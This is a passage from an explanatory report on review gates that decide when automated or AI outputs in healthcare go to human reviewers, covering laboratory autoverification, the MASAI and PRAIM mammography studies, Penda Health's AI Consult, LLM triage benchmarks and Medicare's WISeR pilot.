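| The gate abstains | 0 | 900 | 900 |

Borrowing a nurse from other work is the cheapest option. If the hospital can only add a whole nurse, accepting the nine drafts costs less, even though they are above the usual 1.4% limit. But over an eight-hour day, accepting them lets through about 1.4 errors instead of 0.4. If that exceeds the hospital's limit on severe errors, it has to pay for the nurse or abstain.

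Abstaining causes a large loss here because patients need answers about their medicines. Abstaining is a better response to overload when the questions are less important. If the nine messages were about practical information, the total loss from abstaining would be only 18 an hour, and the gate should not have escalated them anyway.

The hospital could also narrow the tool's scope. For example, it could send questions about drug interactions directly to the pharmacy instead of having the tool draft replies. This moves work from the nurse to the pharmacists, so they need the capacity for it. Asking the nurse to work faster can be worse than any of these options if she then misses many more errors.

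### Checking the reviewers after launch

To measure how often its reviewers miss errors, a hospital can occasionally add drafts with known errors to the queue and remove any approved ones before they reach a patient. It should also record how often reviewers change a draft and how many cases miss their deadline. If reviewers almost never change a draft, either the gate is escalating too much or the reviewers have stopped looking closely, and the planted errors would show which.

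Such monitoring may be rare. Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI in use. None reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the system after launch, though nearly all the projects had involved doctors in development and testing. This does not establish Yesil's conclusion that oversight vanishes once the software goes live, because some hospitals may have had arrangements that the studies did not mention.

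## Gates in use: laboratories, screening, clinics and public decisions

Laboratories, cancer screening programmes and a public insurer already use gates in routine work. Several have published what reviewers found in the cases the gate held back, so we can repeat the hospital example's calculations with real figures instead of invented ones.

### Laboratory results

A laboratory specialist traditionally checks a blood test result before a doctor sees it. With autoverification, software releases the result without that check if it breaks none of a set of fixed rules. *The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time* (Çinpolat, 2026) describes such a system at a 535-bed university hospital in Türkiye that runs about 270,000 tests a month. If a result breaks any rule, the software sends it to a specialist and shows which rule it broke. The system has no overall score, so passing the other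 rules can't make up for breaking one.

| Rule | When the software holds a result | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Critical value | The patient may need urgent care | A dangerously high potassium |
| Delta check | The result has changed too much since the patient's last one, within 90 days | Potassium differs by more than 14.4% |
| Consistency check | Two results from the same patient do not fit together | Direct bilirubin is higher than total bilirubin, which includes it |
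| Release limits | The result lies outside the range for automatic release | Glucose is well above the usual level |
| Equipment and sample | The analyser or its quality control reports a fault | The sample has clotted |

The delta and consistency checks detect contradictions. A critical result may well be correct, but the laboratory still escalates it because of the harm that delay or error would do. The Croatian Society of Medical Biochemistry and Laboratory Medicine also tells laboratories, in its *National recommendations of the Working Group for Post-analytics*, to check every critical result manually and report it to the clinician immediately.

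The Turkish system released 71% of results automatically, but only 21% of tubes had all their results released. One tube usually supplies several tests, and a single held result sends the tube to a specialist. If each result had a 71% chance of release regardless of the others, a tube with four results would have all of them released 26% of the time, and a tube with five results 18% of the time. Release rates for individual tests ranged from 98% for LDL cholesterol to 24% for pro-BNP, a marker of heart failure. The median time to a verified result fell by 12 minutes for routine tests and 6 minutes for emergency tests, and the share of late results fell from 6.4% to 5.8%.

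*Designing and Evaluating an Autoverification RCV-Based System for Thyroid Function Profiles* (Gao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar release rate at a large Beijing hospital, where the system passed 75.2% of 57,488 samples in its first three months. Staff reviewed 381 of the held samples and found that 36 had been held only because a value fell just outside limits that were too tight. After the laboratory adjusted the limits, the release rate rose to 77.8%, and the median time to a result was 89 minutes, compared with 122 before.

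The evidence on the released results is weaker. During a five-day trial, senior technologists rechecked 151 of 4,540 released samples and found no errors. This result is compatible with a true error rate of up to 2%, by the method described earlier for testing cutoffs.

### What delta checks find

A delta check needs a limit that separates a suspicious change from an ordinary one. Both laboratories calculate it as

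RCV = 1.96 · √2 · √(CV_A² + CV_W²),

where RCV is the reference change value, CV_A is the variation of the measurement itself and CV_W is the natural variation within one person, all in percent. For thyroid-stimulating hormone, Gao and colleagues give these as 7.1% and 21.2%, so the result has to change by about 62% to break the rule. For free T4, a thyroid hormone that varies less, the limit is about 29%. The factor of 1.96 means that around 5% of repeat tests on perfectly stable patients will break the rule by chance.

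Most alerts are therefore likely to be false, and *Delta check practices and outcomes* (Schifman, Talbert and Souers, 2017), a study of 49 laboratories, confirms this. It covered 4,505 testing episodes with at least one delta check alert. The laboratories found a problem with the test in about 5% of them, most often an interfering substance in the sample, contamination or clotting. In 33% of episodes, the patient's body had changed. The laboratories reported 56% of the results without any change or comment and withheld 3%.

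Laboratories had hoped delta checks would catch samples labelled with the wrong patient's name, but the checks found only 12, or one in every 375 episodes. Ford (2015), who interviewed two of the researchers, reports that investigations found a testing problem behind 14% of potassium alerts and 2.5% of creatinine alerts. A laboratory short of staff could therefore drop the creatinine check first.

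A yield of 5% can still justify the work, since it is well above the hospital's 1.4% limit for accepting advice about medicines. Delta checks also create few alerts (three per 1,000 tests at the median laboratory).

The true yield may be higher, because laboratories did not investigate nearly a quarter of the episodes. In one laboratory in ten, staff ignored almost 80% or more of the alerts. Laboratories also tended to check only one of the two samples. Ford reports that 24% of the testing problems lay in the earlier sample, but laboratories checked the current sample 36 times as often as the earlier one. The hospital's nurse could make the same mistake by correcting the dose in a draft without correcting the outdated medication list.

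Contradictions between two results from the same sample were much rarer. Gao and colleagues wrote ten rules for combinations of thyroid results that do not fit normal physiology. In a one-week test, the rules flagged 75 of 5,668 samples, and endocrinologists agreed that all 75 deserved attention. Once the system was running, these rules added almost no work for the laboratory, accounting for only 0.4% of holds, compared with 26% for delta checks and 70% for values outside the limits. Perhaps the share fell because a sample that breaks two rules can be counted under the other one.

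### One reader or two: the MASAI trial

In many breast screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial used AI to decide which mammograms need both. The software scores each examination from 1 to 10 and marks suspicious areas on the images. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* explains that examinations scored 1 to 9 go to one radiologist and those scored 10 go to two. The gate controls how much review a case gets, but at least one radiologist always reads the mammogram, so the software never clears a woman by itself.

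Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this arrangement or to two radiologists without AI. In the first results, the arrangement with AI detected 29% more cancers at screening and reduced reading work by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. Higher detection doesn't show whether the single readings missed any cancers, so the final analysis counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening round. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the results after two years in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

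| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The 12% difference in interval cancers could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41), although the university's announcement has the heading "Fewer missed cancer cases". The trial was designed only to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it narrowly did so, since the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The increase in the share of cancers found was statistically significant, but some of it may come from the marks on the images rather than from the choice between one reader and two, because the trial changed both at once.

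A software update can alter this gate even if the cutoff stays at 10. The comparison of versions on past mammograms from Norway found that version 1.7, which MASAI used, gave the top score to 87.1% of screen-detected cancers, while version 2.1 gave it to 93.5%. Under MASAI's rule, the update would cut the share of these cancers read by only one radiologist from 12.9% to 6.5%. This is an improvement, but a programme could not have known about it without testing the new version.

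CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that a new English study will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years.

### A second look on conflict: the PRAIM study

The German PRAIM study is the closest match to the hospital's override rule. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 461,818 women at 12 screening sites, where two radiologists read each examination as usual. If either radiologist found an examination suspicious, a conference of radiologists decided whether to recall the woman for further tests.

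The software, made by the company Vara, sorted the examinations into three groups. It tagged 57% as normal, and radiologists saw the tag in their worklist. It classified about 1.5% as highly suspicious but did not show this to the radiologist at first. The rest carried no label. If a radiologist read a highly suspicious examination as normal, the software's safety net displayed an alert, showed the suspicious area and asked the radiologist to reconsider. The radiologist could accept or reject the suggestion. Showing the alert only after the radiologist has formed an opinion limits over-reliance on the AI.

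The opposite conflict also arose when the software tagged an examination as normal but it still went to the conference. The table compares the two kinds of conflict among the 260,739 women whose examinations at least one radiologist read with the software.

| | Radiologist saw nothing, AI was highly suspicious | AI tagged as normal, case went to the conference |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts | 2,233 | 8,032 |
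| Women recalled | 541 | 1,905 |
| Cancers found | 204 | 20 |
| Cancers per 100 conflicts | 9.1 | 0.25 |
| Cancers per 100 recalls | 38 | 1 |

When alerts prompted radiologists to look again at exams they had read as normal, they found about one cancer for every 11 alerts. Among all the women in this group, screening found cancer in about one in 155. When the AI tagged an exam as normal and the radiologist disagreed, the conflict was 37 times less likely to lead to a cancer diagnosis, although the comparison is rough because seeing the "normal" tag may have influenced the radiologists. The difference suggests that the yield of each type of disagreement should be measured separately. In the hospital, a verifier's objection may justify overriding a draft, even if its approval of a draft that another check has rejected should carry little weight.

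The radiologists accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 alerts. Nobody yet knows how many of the other 1,156 women had cancer, so the true yield may be higher than 9.1%. Eisemann and colleagues planned to find out through two to three years of follow-up. They write that the 204 cancers would otherwise have gone unnoticed, though the second radiologist might have spotted some of them. Of the 204, 61 were growths still confined to the milk ducts, some of which might never have caused harm.

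Screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, and recall rates were similar. These figures are less reliable than MASAI's because PRAIM did not assign women at random. Radiologists chose whether to use the software for each examination, and some used it for examinations tagged as normal and switched to their old software for the rest. The researchers corrected for this statistically. At least one of them works for Vara.

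Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations tagged as normal. Reading work would have fallen by 57%, and detection would still have been about 17% higher than without AI. The programme would have missed the 20 cancers that radiologists found in the 154,891 examinations tagged as normal, or about one per 7,700 examinations. The gate's selective risk is at least this high, because the count excludes any cancers that the radiologists also missed.

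### Getting new evidence instead of a second look

A third breast screening trial, ScreenTrustMRI, dealt with a similar conflict by obtaining different evidence instead of having a radiologist look at the same images again. Hall (2026) reports in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* that the researchers selected 1,315 Swedish women whose mammograms looked normal but whose AI score indicated a high risk of cancer. Some of the women had an MRI scan and the others did not.

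Over 27 months, the researchers counted interval cancers, invasive cancers larger than 15 mm and cancers that had reached the lymph nodes. These occurred in 4.8 per 1,000 women with the scan and 26.1 per 1,000 without it. If the two groups were about equal in size, that is roughly three women with the scan and 17 without it, so the size of the benefit remains uncertain. The trial did not compare the scan with a second look at the mammogram, but it supports the earlier argument that a check adds more when it uses new information.

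### Checking clinicians' notes in Nairobi

At Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, a tool called AI Consult reads a clinician's notes during the visit and checks them against Kenyan guidelines. iAfrica describes three grades of alert: green for no issues, yellow for a warning and red for a critical safety concern. Clinicians decide whether to act on an alert, and patients never see the tool.

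A first study, by Penda Health and OpenAI in 2025, covered nearly 40,000 visits. iAfrica reports that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, as judged by independent physicians. Following the alerts might have prevented two patient deaths during the study. In WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, a clinical officer, who sees patients without a doctor, says the tool made her check an infant more closely. She heard a sign of a heart defect, and a specialist confirmed it.

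In the next study, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested whether the tool improved patient outcomes. They randomly assigned clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Experts judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days. According to epocrates, treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of those whose clinicians did not. The difference was not significant, and hospital admissions and deaths were also similar. Notes, diagnoses and treatment plans were better with the tool, and experts judged more than 90% of 1,000 high-severity alerts safe and appropriate.

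The trial does not rule out that the tool helps or harms patients. The failure rate was 2%, so the two groups together had only about 200 failures. By a rough calculation, which assumes equal groups and ignores any similarity between patients of the same clinician, the results are consistent with anything from 0.4 percentage points fewer failures to 0.8 more. Most patients also recover within two weeks whatever the clinician does, and some errors, such as a missed heart defect, may take longer to cause harm.

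In this design, a red alert returns to the clinician who made the flagged decision, and that clinician can dismiss it. This is not an escalation, because nobody else has to deal with the case, and better alerts wouldn't change that. A clinic could fix this by sending every dismissed red alert to a second clinician before the patient leaves. Whether it has enough staff to do so depends on how often clinicians dismiss red alerts.

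### Do chatbots miss emergencies?

A chatbot that advises patients directly has to decide whether each patient can wait. It misses an escalation when it tells someone with an emergency to stay at home or see a doctor later. Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) reported that a model did this in 51.6% of the emergency cases in their benchmark. Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise*, argue that part of the failure comes from the test, which required the model to answer with a single letter for one of four levels of urgency, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department.

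An earlier study by some of the same researchers compared answering with a letter to answering in ordinary writing. For one case of severe asthma, GPT-5.2 and two Gemini models gave the right answer in 0–24% of attempts when they had to choose a letter, and in all attempts when they could write freely. Two Claude models did no worse when choosing a letter. Across all cases, a more natural conversation made a much smaller difference, raising accuracy from 63.6% to 70.1%. That still left about 30% of answers wrong, though some of those would have been too cautious.

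The new study looked for the source of the difference inside three small open models, using 60 cases. A simple classifier could detect from a model's internal state whether a case was an emergency, with an AUROC of at least 0.95, whichever type of answer the model had to give. The signal was weaker at the point where the model chose a letter. This suggests that the model's internal state represented the urgency of the case, but that the model lost some of that information when it converted its assessment into a letter. Fraile Navarro and colleagues do not rule out other differences.

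Letting the models write freely had mixed results. Gemma 3 4B got about ten more answers right out of 60, but the larger Gemma 3 12B got six fewer and Qwen3-8B four fewer, though the result for Qwen could be chance. Some of Gemma 3 12B's written answers set conditions, such as going to the emergency department if blood pressure was above 180/120 and to a clinic the same day if it was between 140 and 180, but the scoring forced each answer into one of the four levels.

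A conditional answer may be medically sensible, but it leaves the final decision to the patient, who may not own a blood pressure monitor. If the hospital's model drafted such a reply, the gate should prompt her for the reading and alert a nurse if none arrives. Because of the format problem, a hospital should also test its gate on the kind of output it will release. Neither a 52% failure rate nor a good score on lettered answers shows how safe written replies are. UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, a commentary on recent triage studies, advises patients not to use public chatbots for triage at present.

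### Medicare's AI pilot

Medicare, the US public insurance programme for people over 65 and some younger people with disabilities, is testing a gate for deciding whether to pay for treatment. *AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states* (Knowles, 2026) describes the six-year pilot, called WISeR. It covers 15 treatments that the agency in charge considers prone to overuse or fraud, such as steroid injections for back pain. A doctor uploads the reasons for the treatment, and an AI system run by a technology company assesses them. The system can approve a request, but a clinician at the company must review any refusal.

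| What the agency says | What patients and doctors report |
|---|---|
| Doctors get an answer within 72 hours | Some patients in Washington state have waited four weeks or longer |
| A clinician reviews every refusal by the AI | An 83-year-old man received three refusals, and learned at the third that AI had made the decision |

These are individual accounts, and the second does not prove that anyone broke the rule, because a clinician may have reviewed all three refusals and agreed with them without the patient hearing about it. Doctors also told Knowles that some of the companies were hard to reach or struggled to explain a refusal. The agency could help show whether the review works by publishing how often clinicians reverse the AI's refusals and how often they uphold one that later proves wrong.

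Some laws impose a similar rule on private insurers. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, forbids the health insurers it covers from letting AI deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or another qualified clinician has to make those decisions, but the act does not forbid automatic approval.

The case for treating approvals and refusals differently is that their errors harm different people. A wrong approval usually costs the insurer money, whereas a wrong refusal can leave a patient in pain, and the patient is less able to bear the loss. The case is weaker for risky treatments, because a wrong approval may then lead to an operation the patient didn't need.

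How well the rule protects patients depends on how many wrong refusals the reviewers catch. In an invented example, the AI approves 700 of 1,000 requests and proposes to refuse the other 300, 60 of them wrongly. Reviewers who miss 30% of these errors would let 18 wrong refusals stand, and reviewers who miss 70% would let 42 stand.

Delay can also defeat the rule, because a patient whose request is still waiting after four weeks has no treatment, even though nobody has refused it. The California act therefore covers delay as well as denial. An insurer could go further and automatically approve any request that no clinician has refused by the deadline, which would make the insurer bear the cost of its own backlog.

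### From structured results to free text

The gates with the best evidence compare a few well-defined things. When they hand a case to a reviewer, the reviewer can see the specific cause, such as a named rule or a marked area on an image. Their operators can also find out later whether a decision was right.

| Gate | What it compares | How an error comes to light |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | A number with fixed limits and the patient's other results | A repeat test or a new sample |
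| Breast screening | A radiologist's reading with an AI score for the same images | A biopsy, or a cancer diagnosed before the next screening |
| Penda Health | A clinician's notes with national guidelines | Expert review and follow-up after 14 days |
| Medicare | A doctor's reasons with the conditions for payment | A new request from the doctor, if there is one |

The hospital can't apply these gates' error rates to replies in ordinary language. A laboratory can calculate how much a potassium result should vary, but no formula gives the normal variation of a sentence. The software has to extract a claim from a reply before comparing it with anything, and it makes errors in doing so. A reply can also omit a warning, which a number can't, and omissions caused most of the severe errors in medical advice that Wu and colleagues found. Clinicians have to judge whether advice such as "this usually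 passes" was good, because no test like a biopsy can settle it.

A reply is more like a tube than a single result, because it contains several claims and the gate holds the whole reply if any one of them is flagged. If each claim independently had a 5% chance of being flagged, the gate would hold about 40% of replies with ten claims. The Turkish laboratory could release a tube's other results while one waited, but the hospital can't safely send a reply with the dose missing.

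Parts of a reply can still go through checks like a laboratory's. The hospital could extract every medicine, dose and date from a draft into fixed fields, then hold the draft if a dose is outside the usual range or differs from the last prescription, or if a medicine conflicts with a recorded allergy. These rules could catch the wrong dose in the dizzy patient's draft but not the reassurance that her dizziness would pass, so a nurse still has to read that part.
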